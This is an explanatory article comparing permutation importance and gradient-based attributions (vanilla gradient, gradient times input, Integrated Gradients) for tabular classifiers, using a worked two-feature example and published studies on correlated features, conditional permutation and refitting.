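# Permutation and Gradient Explanations of Tabular Classifiers, and What SmoothGrad Changes

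## Tabular classifiers and what an importance score can mean

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts a category for each row of a table. For example, it might predict whether a borrower will default or whether a patient has a disease. The input columns are called features, and the column it predicts is the label. Accurate classifiers tend to be too large to trace by hand, so people often use an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measures how much each feature matters to the model or to one of its predictions.

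Several methods produce such a list. Permutation importance is the increase in the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) after shuffling one feature's values among the rows. The vanilla gradient, also known as saliency, is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature at one input. SmoothGrad averages that derivative over copies of the input with random noise added. The results look alike on a bar chart, but the methods mostly measure different things.

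### From a row to a class score

Some columns of a table are numeric, such as income or blood pressure. Others are categorical, such as region or blood type, and real tables often have dates and free text as well. Most models do arithmetic on their inputs, so the non-numeric columns have to be converted to numbers first.

Numeric columns are usually standardised by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If incomes average £40,000 with a standard deviation of £15,000, an income of £55,000 becomes 1.0. A model that only compares income with thresholds doesn't need this, since a threshold works equally well in any units. A derivative does depend on units, and standardising at least makes a change of one mean one standard deviation in every column. For categorical columns a common choice is one-hot encoding, which replaces the region column with one column per region,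 with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) instead numbers the categories in alphabetical order and treats the codes as ordinary numbers. The benchmark in *Beyond IID* (2026) turns each date into ten numeric features and each text entry into a vector of 32 numbers.

"One number per feature" is ambiguous because a feature can be an original column or one of the model's encoded inputs. Permutation can shuffle the original region column as a whole. Gradients are taken with respect to the model's inputs, so a region column with 50 categories yields 50 derivatives after one-hot encoding, and the analyst has to decide how to combine them.

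The output needs the same care. A typical classifier computes a real number for each class, the logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. "Class score" can refer to either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods, take the logit as the function to explain. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, work with predicted probabilities. With two classes and a single logit z, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the two derivatives differ by a factor:

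∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

In a binary classifier, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at p = 0.75 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Within one prediction this factor is the same for every feature, so both gradients rank the features the same way. Comparisons between predictions may change, because a confident prediction has a small probability gradient even where the logit gradient is large. With three or more classes, each probability depends on all the logits, so even the ranking within one prediction can change.

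### Which models people use on tables

For about two decades, tree ensembles were the default classifiers for tabular data. A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each branching point and sends the row left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the trees before it, then adds up the outputs of all the trees. In a worked example from *TREX* (2020), two trees that output 5 and 3.8 give a total of 8.8. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), boosted trees beat neural networks and linear models on all three medical datasets tested.

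Boosted trees have since lost that lead on small and medium-sized tables. When the benchmark *TabArena* (2025) launched, neural networks had caught up with them, given enough time for tuning and for combining several versions of a model. Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of neural network, already did best on the smaller datasets. Developers pretrain these networks on a very large number of prediction tasks, often on artificial tables. An analyst then supplies the labelled training rows together with the rows to classify, and the network returns predictions in a single pass, with no training on the new table. The maximum table size has grown quickly. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a limit of 1,000 rows for the original TabPFN of 2023 and a million for TabPFN-3, released in 2026.

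The broadest comparison, *Beyond IID*, covers 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models did significantly better than all other models on half the datasets and matched the best of the others on another fifth. Only two properties of the data predicted worse results for foundation models after controlling for the rest: more than 100,000 training rows, and grouped data, where the test rows come from hospitals or customers that do not appear in training. Several people who ran the benchmark also develop foundation models that compete in it, which is a reason for some caution about the wins but hardly about the losses.

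By November 2026 the gap on ordinary tables was wide. Every size of the Kumo Tabular model that Qu and colleagues built at NVIDIA scores more than 300 Elo points above the best tuned trees and conventional networks on TabArena's 51 datasets. On the usual Elo scale, a 300-point lead corresponds to winning about 85% of head-to-head comparisons. The weak spots are still grouped data, where their largest model came fourth behind two tuned networks and the boosted-tree package LightGBM, and tables with more than 100,000 training rows, where it came ninth.

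People also choose models for reasons other than accuracy. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, found that Google's TabFM predicted changes in company earnings more accurately than tree models, but several of the tree models were faster. The models firms use also lag behind those that win benchmarks. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting made up 32% of all AI use cases, by far the largest share of any model type.

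Trees are still widely used, and they are awkward for gradient explanations. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that an ensemble of trees is a simple function, which means it takes a constant value on each of finitely many regions. Its gradient is therefore zero inside every region. Permutation importance needs only predictions and labels, so it works on any of these models. Comparing it with a gradient on the same model requires a differentiable model, which in practice means a neural network, and the gradient results won't transfer to the boosted trees that a bank is likely to be running.

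Tabular foundation models are networks, so they have gradients, but their input includes the training rows. With different rows, the same weights compute a different function of the features, so an attribution describes the weights and the supplied table together.

### Three questions about one feature

Suppose a credit model adds 0.02 to the predicted probability of repayment for each year an applicant has lived at the same address, up to ten years, and nothing for later years. How important is address history to the model's prediction for an applicant who has lived at the same address for fifteen years?

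The vanilla gradient measures whether a small change in the feature would move the output. The feature isn't important at all in this sense, because fourteen years and sixteen years give the same prediction and the derivative is zero.

Someone might instead want to know how much the feature contributed to this prediction compared with a baseline, a reference value that stands for the feature being absent. The applicant's address history contributes 0.20 compared with that of a person who moved in yesterday, but only 0.04 compared with that of a person who has been there for eight years. Sarpong and Commey list the common baselines, including a vector of zeros, the population mean and rows drawn from the training data, and they argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Shapley values address this question by dividing the gap between a prediction and its baseline among the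 features.

An importance score can also describe whether the model's accuracy depends on the feature, which requires labels and a whole dataset rather than one applicant. Paillard and colleagues define the risk of a model f as its expected loss, R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], where L is the loss, X the features and Y the label. Many importance measures are differences between two such risks. Permutation importance, for example, is the loss on shuffled data minus the loss on intact data. If every applicant in the test set has been settled for more than ten years, shuffling the address column changes no prediction and the importance is exactly zero. The importance could be large if the data included many recent movers. But it would be zero on average if address history were unrelated to repayment and to every other column, even though the model's output would still change with address history.

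Each of these answers is correct for its own question. The derivative and the contribution are local because they explain one prediction, while the dependence of accuracy on a feature is global because it describes the model over a dataset. People often average local attributions into a global one, for example by taking the mean absolute gradient over all rows. This ranks features by how much the output moves, without using the labels, so a feature that the model uses badly can still rank first.

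The distinction is easy to lose in practice. Of the firms using AI that the Bank of England surveyed, 72% used "feature importance" and 64% used Shapley explanations. The survey describes both as showing how much each input contributes to a model's predictions, which fits Shapley values but describes a ranking by loss rather poorly.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

An attribution can describe a model accurately and still be a poor guide to the process that produced the data. For example, a table of patients might contain both weight and body-mass index, which carry much of the same information. One network may rely mainly on weight and another mainly on the index, with the same accuracy. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect.

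Paillard and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to a trained model from its importance to the best possible predictor. They show that the error in using the first to estimate the second depends mainly on the model's excess risk, which is how much worse its expected loss is than the lowest achievable. Excess risk comes from a class of models that is too limited, a finite training set and randomness in training. They advise averaging the predictions of several models and explaining the resulting ensemble, which is usually more accurate, instead of averaging the explanations of the separate models. This is sensible for a biologist looking for drug targets, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to find out why a particular deployed model refused a loan, because the auditor needs to explain that model, including its flaws.

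Even the best possible predictor only captures associations. A hospital model may depend heavily on whether a doctor ordered a certain test, but ordering it for more patients would not make them ill. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, give causal explanations only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

### Permutation and perturbation

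The terms "permutation" and "perturbation" are easily confused. In "permutation importance", permutation means shuffling one column among the rows. (Work on Shapley values also uses the word in a different sense, for an ordering of the features.) Perturbation is the broader term, covering any method that changes inputs and observes the output without using gradients. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) follows this usage, grouping permutation importance under perturbation with Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near one input.

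Permutation importance can reasonably be grouped with LIME and Shapley values as a "perturbation" method, but many papers that compare perturbation and "gradient" methods test only the other two. LIME and Shapley values usually explain single predictions and need no labels, whereas permutation importance describes a dataset and requires labels. An experiment that finds LIME less stable than a gradient is therefore not evidence about the stability of permutation importance.

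### The running example

A model with two features is enough to show most of these differences in exact numbers. Its output is

f(x) = 0.5Φ(8x₁) + 0.5Φ(x₂)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal: Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. It rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at z = 0. The two features are independent standard normal variables, so they need no further scaling, and the label is 1 with probability f(x) and 0 otherwise. The output is already a probability, and it serves as the class score too.

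Each feature controls one of the two terms, and each term ranges from 0 to 0.5. They differ in how fast they get there:

| Value of the feature | Feature 1's term, 0.5Φ(8x₁) | Feature 2's term, 0.5Φ(x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| −0.5 | 0.000 | 0.154 |
| −0.25 | 0.011 | 0.201 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.489 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.346 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.489 |

Nearly all of the rise in feature 1's term happens between −0.25 and 0.25, which contains about 20% of the rows. Feature 2's term rises by the same amount between −2 and 2, which contains about 95% of the rows. Feature 1's term resembles a tree's split at zero with a slightly rounded edge, but it has a derivative everywhere.

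The model's output f(x) is also the true probability of the label. The model therefore has zero excess risk, so a surprising attribution can't be the result of poor training. The labels are still partly random given x, and even the best possible guesses based on f are correct on only about 73.6% of rows.

The input to explain is (0.5, 0). Φ(8 × 0.5) = Φ(4) ≈ 0.99997 and Φ(0) = 0.5, so f(0.5, 0) ≈ 0.75. This point lies on the flat part of the curve for feature 1, half a standard deviation past the centre of the switch, and at the middle of the slope for feature 2, where the curve is steepest.

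## Permutation importance: shuffling a column and measuring the loss

A column's permutation importance is the rise in the model's loss when the column's values are shuffled across rows. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the values but removes their information about the labels. The score takes little compute but is easy to misread when features are correlated, as they are in most real tables.

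### From random forests to any model

Breiman proposed the method in *Random Forests* (2001) as a way to interpret a forest of a thousand trees. Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them. These out-of-bag rows can be used to test the tree without setting aside more data. Breiman shuffled one feature among each tree's out-of-bag rows, ran the altered rows down the tree and recorded the predicted classes. Each row was then assigned the class with the most votes among the trees that had not trained on it. The feature's score was the percentage increase in the misclassification rate after shuffling.

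One of Breiman's examples used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict each member's party. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate. A forest trained on that issue alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16, which is consistent with the issue's high permutation importance.

The importance scores and the errors of retrained forests agreed less well on a diabetes dataset. A forest trained on the top-ranked feature alone had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all the features. Adding the second-ranked feature reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding the third-ranked one instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to the second feature carrying some of the same information as the first. So even in the original paper, a high score did not mean that a feature added much to the others.

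Nothing about shuffling requires a forest. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the same quantity for any fixed prediction model and any loss. In practice the procedure is:

1. Compute the model's average loss on a set of labelled rows.
2. Shuffle column j among those rows, leaving the labels and all other columns in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered rows, without retraining it, and compute the average loss again.
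4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles, average the results, restore the column and move on to the next.

As a formula, the permutation importance of feature j is

PIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X′))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

where X is a row, Y its label and X′ the same row with its value of feature j replaced by the value from another, randomly chosen row.

Fisher and colleagues mostly use the ratio of the two losses instead of their difference, and call it model reliance. A value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. Values below 1 are possible if the model has a relationship backwards, such as treating a sign of illness as a sign of good health, because shuffling then lowers the loss. Within one model, the ratio and the difference rank the features identically, since every score uses the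 same original loss. They can disagree between models, because the same increase in loss gives a higher ratio when the original loss is smaller.

### What the score works out to

For a linear model the score has a simple form. Let f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, with every feature standardised and independent of the others, and let e = Y − f(X) be the model's error on an intact row. Shuffling feature j changes the prediction by βⱼ(Xⱼ′ − Xⱼ), so the squared loss on that row changes by

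(e − βⱼ(Xⱼ′ − Xⱼ))² − e² = βⱼ²(Xⱼ′ − Xⱼ)² − 2eβⱼ(Xⱼ′ − Xⱼ)

The last term averages to zero as long as the errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated with the feature, which is the case for the true model. The difference between two independent draws from a distribution with variance 1 has variance 2. What remains is

PIⱼ = 2βⱼ²

Half of this increase in loss comes from losing the information in the feature, and replacing the column with its mean would cause only this half. The other half comes from the random values that replaced the original ones. Because the weight is squared, a feature with twice the weight gets four times the score.

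In *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove the same result for a least-squares fit scored on its own training rows. In this case, the result holds even if the features are correlated, because the errors of a least-squares fit are always uncorrelated with each feature.

The running example, f(x) = 0.5Φ(8x₁) + 0.5Φ(x₂), is not linear, but the same steps work. For a classifier the squared loss is (Y − f(X))², with Y equal to 0 or 1. The model outputs the true probability, so its errors average to zero at every input and the last term vanishes again. The score is then twice the variance of the term that contains the shuffled feature:

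- Feature 1: 2 · Var(0.5Φ(8x₁)) = 0.5 · Var(Φ(8x₁)) = 0.111
- Feature 2: 2 · Var(0.5Φ(x₂)) = 0.5 · Var(Φ(x₂)) = 0.042

When x₂ is standard normal, Φ(x₂) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, which gives a score of 0.042. Φ(8x₁) is close to a coin flip between 0 and 1. An exact coin flip has variance 1/4 and would score 0.125, but Φ(8x₁) rises steeply from 0 to 1 instead of jumping, which lowers its score to 0.111.

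Feature 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as important as feature 2, although both terms range from 0 to 0.5. This is because most rows are at one end or the other of feature 1's range, so shuffling it often changes its term by nearly the full 0.5. The loss on intact data is 0.174, so the model reliance is 1.64 for feature 1 and 1.24 for feature 2. These scores describe the model over all rows, not at the specific input (0.5, 0). When the features are normally distributed, the average squared gradient puts an upper bound on the scores.

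### Choices that change the score

The loss matters a great deal. The table gives the exact scores for the running example under three losses.

| Loss | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.111 | 0.042 | 2.7 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.222 | 0.014 | 15.9 |
| Margin | 0.222 | 0.083 | 2.7 |

Feature 2 looks almost irrelevant when the loss is the misclassification rate. The model predicts class 1 whenever 8x₁ + x₂ is positive, and x₂ is rarely large enough to change the sign. Shuffling feature 2 changes many probabilities by a fair amount, but few of them cross 0.5, and only those that do affect the misclassification rate. That loss is right for a lender that accepts or rejects applicants at exactly that cutoff, but a lender that sets interest rates from the probabilities needs a loss that depends on their values.

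The margin is the predicted probability of the true class minus the largest probability among the other classes. According to the SAS software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and the statistician Adele Cutler dropped the misclassification rate in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables, and recommended the margin instead.

Another choice is whether to use the training rows or held-out ones. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.1 to a standardised feature that is pure noise. On the training rows, the feature's score is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, because those rows contain the chance pattern that produced the weight. On new rows, the expected score is zero, because the feature adds the same error before and after the shuffle. Scores on training rows therefore show what the model learned, including its mistakes, while scores on held-out rows show what helps it predict. Fisher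 and colleagues prove that the two scores converge for a large enough sample and a limited enough class of models, so a held-out set isn't strictly necessary. I would not rely on that result for a large neural network, where such guarantees tend to be weakest.

The number of shuffles affects only the precision of the importance score. With 1,000 test rows and one shuffle, feature 2's score of 0.042 has a standard error of about 0.0055. More shuffles can reduce this to about 0.0038 at best, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of test rows. Fisher and colleagues get the effect of unlimited shuffles by pairing every row with every other row, which takes n(n − 1) predictions for n rows. For large tables, they suggest splitting the rows in half and swapping the feature's values between the halves.

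One-hot columns for the same variable need to be shuffled together. If an analyst shuffles only the "Scotland" column in a set of region columns, any row that changes from 0 to 1 belongs to two regions and any row that changes from 1 to 0 belongs to none, both of which are impossible. Applying the same reordering to all the region columns gives each row a valid region from some other row. The definition of model reliance allows this because its "feature" can be any set of columns.

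### Correlated features and impossible rows

Real columns constrain each other in the same way, if less strictly. If two standardised normal features have a correlation of 0.9, their difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.45, so the two values are nearly always close. Shuffling either column removes the correlation and raises that standard deviation to √2 = 1.41. The two values differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3% of the real rows and about 34% of the shuffled ones. Much of the score then depends on the model's output for rows unlike any in its training data.

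*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), an expanded version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Such rows are harmless if the model is right about them. If the two features of the running example had a correlation of 0.9 and nothing else changed, their scores would still be 0.111 and 0.042, because the formula for f remains correct on unlikely rows. A trained model may be wrong on such rows, because its training data barely constrain its output far from the real rows. The score there reflects how that particular kind of model extrapolates.

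To measure how correlation between features distorts permutation importance, Hooker and colleagues simulated data from a known linear formula with ten features. Features 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, feature 6 had a coefficient of 0, and features 7 to 10 had coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Features 1 and 2 were either independent or had a correlation of 0.9, and all the others were independent. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows at a time, then ranked the features by permutation importance.

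When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the order of their coefficients for all three kinds of model. At a correlation of 0.9, the order was still right for the linear models, but for the forests and networks, features 1 and 2 ranked above features 3, 4 and 5, although all five have the same coefficient. Features 1 and 2 also often ranked above feature 9, which has a larger coefficient. In a second simulation with up to 5,000 rows, more data removed the bias when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

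A smaller experiment shows how this happens. The outcome depends only on x₁, which has a correlation of 0.9 with x₂. No training rows lie in the corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, so each tree's prediction there comes from a leaf fitted to rows elsewhere. Some of these leaves were fitted to rows where both features are high, and others to rows where both are low. The forest averages their predictions, and the result varies with x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many rows into such corners and raises the loss, which makes an irrelevant feature look useful. A hundred neural networks trained on similar data agreed near the real rows but diverged away from them, and these erratic predictions also raise the loss after a shuffle.

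The simulations use a linear true relationship, very little noise and a numeric outcome, and they don't include boosted trees or the newer foundation models. The size of the bias could easily differ for those models. But the mechanism requires only a flexible model and correlated columns, and even a more accurate model is unlikely to be reliable on impossible combinations that shuffling creates, such as a pregnant man.

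### A useless feature that keeps its score

Even a linear model can give a positive score to a useless feature. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, prove this for a model with a fixed training set and an unlimited number of test rows. Suppose feature j has a true weight of zero but is correlated with useful features. Its permutation score then approaches

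2ŵⱼ · uᵀC(w − ŵ)

Here ŵⱼ is the trained model's weight on the useless feature, u contains the coefficients for predicting that feature from the others, C is the covariance matrix of the other features, and w − ŵ is the error in their weights. All of these are usually non-zero after training on a finite dataset.

For example, suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is a useless feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The correct weights are (1, 0), but training gives (0.9, 0.1). The score of x₂ is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.018. The score is the same if the model errs in the other direction, with weights (1.1, −0.1). If the features were uncorrelated, it would be zero.

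The useless feature's score of 0.018 is tiny next to feature 1's, so it hardly affects a ranking. But with enough test rows, a significance test will distinguish 0.018 from zero, making the useless feature appear important. More training rows reduce this problem by shrinking the errors in the weights.

Experiments by Chamma and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained neural networks on simulated tables of 300 rows and 100 features, with correlations from 0 to 0.8 inside blocks of ten features, and tested each feature at the 5% level. As the correlation grew, ordinary permutation flagged useless features more often than the intended 5%, but it ranked useful features above useless ones about as well as a corrected method did. Hooker and colleagues found a more serious problem, errors in the ranking itself, but they were comparing useful features with one another, which is harder than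 separating useful features from useless ones.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is conditional permutation, which shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. The version by Chamma and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train a second model, such as a random forest, to predict feature j from all the other features.
2. Split each value of feature j into this prediction and a residual, the part left over.
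3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Run the original classifier on the reconstructed column and measure the increase in loss.

With a correlation of 0.9, a row with a high x₁ now gets a new x₂ that is also high, so the classifier is tested on rows similar to its training data. For the useless feature with a weight of 0.1, the conditional score is exactly zero. In the simulations, the method kept the false positive rate at 5%. On data from 8,357 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, it rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary permutation had marked as important for predicting age. Nobody knows which of the 16 are truly useless, so the result shows that the choice of method changes which features are marked as important on real data, but not which method was right.

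Shuffling residuals requires an extra model for every feature, and each of these models can be wrong. It also assumes that the spread of the residuals doesn't depend on the other features. If incomes vary more among older people than among younger ones, the shuffle will give some young people implausible incomes. Fisher and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this assumption by exchanging values only between rows that match on all other features. However, exact matches are rare unless the other features are few and discrete.

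Refitting avoids the unrealistic rows that shuffling can create. The analyst removes the feature, trains a new model and compares the two losses. This takes one training run per feature, which requires a lot of compute for a large network. It should require much less for a tabular foundation model, which needs only a second pass over the table without the column. However, the result no longer describes the original model. Fisher and colleagues call it algorithm reliance because the two models share only the training algorithm.

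Some analysts shuffle the column before refitting instead of removing it, which keeps the number of features the same. Hooker and colleagues applied this to hourly bicycle rentals and found that temperature, which seemed important in the ordinary permutation scores of a random forest, became quite unimportant. The dataset also has a column for the "feels-like" temperature, which probably explains most of the drop. They warn against using this variant for significance tests. When they added useless features that were correlated with useful ones, the false positive rate of a test at the 5% level was often far above 5%. Replacement values that preserved the correlations brought the rate back to about 5%, so they prefer to generate such values and then refit.

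An option that takes less computation is to shuffle correlated features as a group, with the same reordering for all of them. This keeps the relationships inside the group intact and requires no extra models. However, the analyst has to choose the groups and gets only one score for each, and the shuffling still breaks any correlation between the group and the remaining features.

Maasland, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm*, try to recover a score for each feature by shuffling features in pairs, refitting the model each time, and averaging each feature's results, weighted by its correlations with its partners. On a classification version of the ten-feature simulation, this ranked the features correctly, whereas shuffling one feature at a time and refitting had ranked the two correlated features too low. The method failed when they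 correlated a useful feature with the useless one, because the two shared the credit. The number of refits grows with the square of the number of features, so their dataset of 377 gut bacteria would need about 71,000 without a cutoff that skips weakly correlated pairs.

### What a conditional score measures

Conditional permutation and refitting measure something different from ordinary permutation importance, although they are often presented as corrections to it. Ordinary permutation measures how much accuracy the model would lose if a column turned into noise, while the conditional score measures how much the model gains from information that only this column provides. The two are equal when features are independent. If the features of the running example had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores would be 0.038 and 0.008, compared with 0.111 and 0.042 for ordinary permutation. The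 model would be the same in both cases, and extrapolation error would cause none of the gap. Refitting without the feature would give 0.019 and 0.004, exactly half the conditional scores, because a refitted model loses the feature's information but doesn't receive random values in its place.

Which of these to use depends on the purpose. A hospital deciding whether to pay for another blood test should use a conditional score or a refit, since a test that repeats what is in the other columns would waste money. A bank worried that a faulty data feed might attach one customer's income to another's record should use ordinary permutation, because it creates the same kind of mismatched rows that the model would face.

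### Two identical columns

The difference is clearest when a table contains the same information twice, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. After standardisation the two columns are identical. Suppose the outcome is the temperature plus noise, and compare a linear model with weights (1, 0) to one with weights (0.5, 0.5). The two models give the same prediction for every real row, so no accuracy test can tell them apart. Their scores under squared loss are:

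| Method | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one column | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Refit without one column | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shuffle both columns together | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary permutation describes each model's weights correctly, but its scores for the two models give different impressions of whether temperature matters. In the second model, the two scores add up to only half the joint score. Conditional permutation and refitting give the same answer for both models, which a careless reader could take to mean that temperature is useless. Chamma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and trace it to the definition of conditional importance, so a better algorithm would not remove it. Only the joint shuffle shows that the model depends heavily on temperature, and the analyst has to know beforehand that the columns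 belong together.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general requirement that a redundant column should not change which factor an explanation identifies as important. Ordinary permutation can badly violate this requirement. The weights (3, −2) also produce the same predictions, but give scores of 18 and 8.

The training method determines which of these models the analyst gets. A penalty on the squared weights leads to (0.5, 0.5), and a random forest uses both copies about equally often, as Breiman pointed out in 2001. Other methods may rely on just one column, and a new random seed may change which one. This is another case of the Rashomon effect, which Donnelly, Katta and colleagues warn can lead researchers to draw conflicting conclusions from the same dataset.

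Fisher and colleagues respond by reporting a range, which they call model class reliance. It runs from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type whose loss is close to that of a reference model. For the duplicated temperature, the lowest reliance on either column is 1, which means no reliance, so an accurate model can do without either one. They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they had to assume that at least one of their own accurate imitations relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

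## Gradient saliency on tabular features

Unlike permutation importance, gradient methods can explain a single prediction and need no labels, but they require access to the model's internal calculations. The vanilla gradient measures the slope of the score with respect to each feature. People easily mistake this slope for the feature's contribution to the score, but the two can rank the features in opposite orders.

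### Slopes, products and path integrals

For a class score f and an input x, the vanilla gradient is the list of derivatives ∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂ and so on, all evaluated at x. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, treat these derivatives as the coefficients of a linear model that holds only near x. If each feature changes by a small amount δᵢ, then

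f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A derivative of 0.2 means that raising the feature by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. The approximation can be very inaccurate for larger steps. Many people keep only the absolute value of each derivative, which is enough to rank the features but hides whether raising a feature raises or lowers the score.

Even in a linear model, a coefficient alone doesn't show how much a feature added to one prediction, because that also depends on the feature's value. As Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out, practitioners debugging a linear model usually look at the product of the two. Gradient times input does the same for a network:

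xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model with no constant term, the products of each feature's gradient and its value add up to the prediction. In a nonlinear model they generally don't, because the slope at x can differ from the slopes between zero and x.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, uses the slopes along the whole way. The analyst picks a baseline x′ and draws a straight line from it to x. The method averages each derivative over that line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

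IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The results have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in the score:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, the score changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate gives the total change in the score. The proof requires a continuous score, which rules out trees.

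Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how that total is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5. From a baseline of (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. The division also depends on the path. Starting from (0, 0), raising x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ would give all the credit to x₂.

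Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, according to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), who prove four replacements in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. The choice of path makes no difference in a model that only adds up one term per feature, such as the running example.

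### Access and cost

Anyone who can send rows to a model can shuffle a column and see how the predictions change, but computing a gradient requires the weights, or at least software that can differentiate the model. A bank that buys its credit scores from an outside supplier therefore usually can't compute one. It could approximate each derivative by changing one feature slightly and comparing predictions, which takes at least one extra prediction per feature.

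Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, but requires access to the network. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, say the pass takes no more computation than four to six evaluations of the model, however many features it has. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300 such gradients for each prediction.

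For a table with 1,000 rows and 50 features, permutation importance with ten shuffles per column requires 501,000 predictions. Vanilla gradients for all the rows take at most as much computation as 6,000 predictions, about 80 times less. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes up to as much as 300,000 predictions, which removes most of that advantage. Permutation importance can't be used on a single row because there is nothing to shuffle.

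### Saturation in the running example

The derivatives of f(x) = 0.5Φ(8x₁) + 0.5Φ(x₂) are

∂f/∂x₁ = 4φ(8x₁)  and  ∂f/∂x₂ = 0.5φ(x₂)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. At (0.5, 0) they are 4φ(4) = 0.0005 and 0.5φ(0) = 0.199. The vanilla gradient is therefore about 370 times larger for feature 2, which permutation importance ranks second.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
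|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient at (0.5, 0) | 0.0005 | 0.199 |
| Gradient times input at (0.5, 0) | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.250 | 0 |
| Permutation importance, all rows | 0.111 | 0.042 |

Feature 1's term has reached its maximum of 0.5 and is now flat, so changing the feature slightly no longer affects the output. Researchers call this saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason the output isn't 0.

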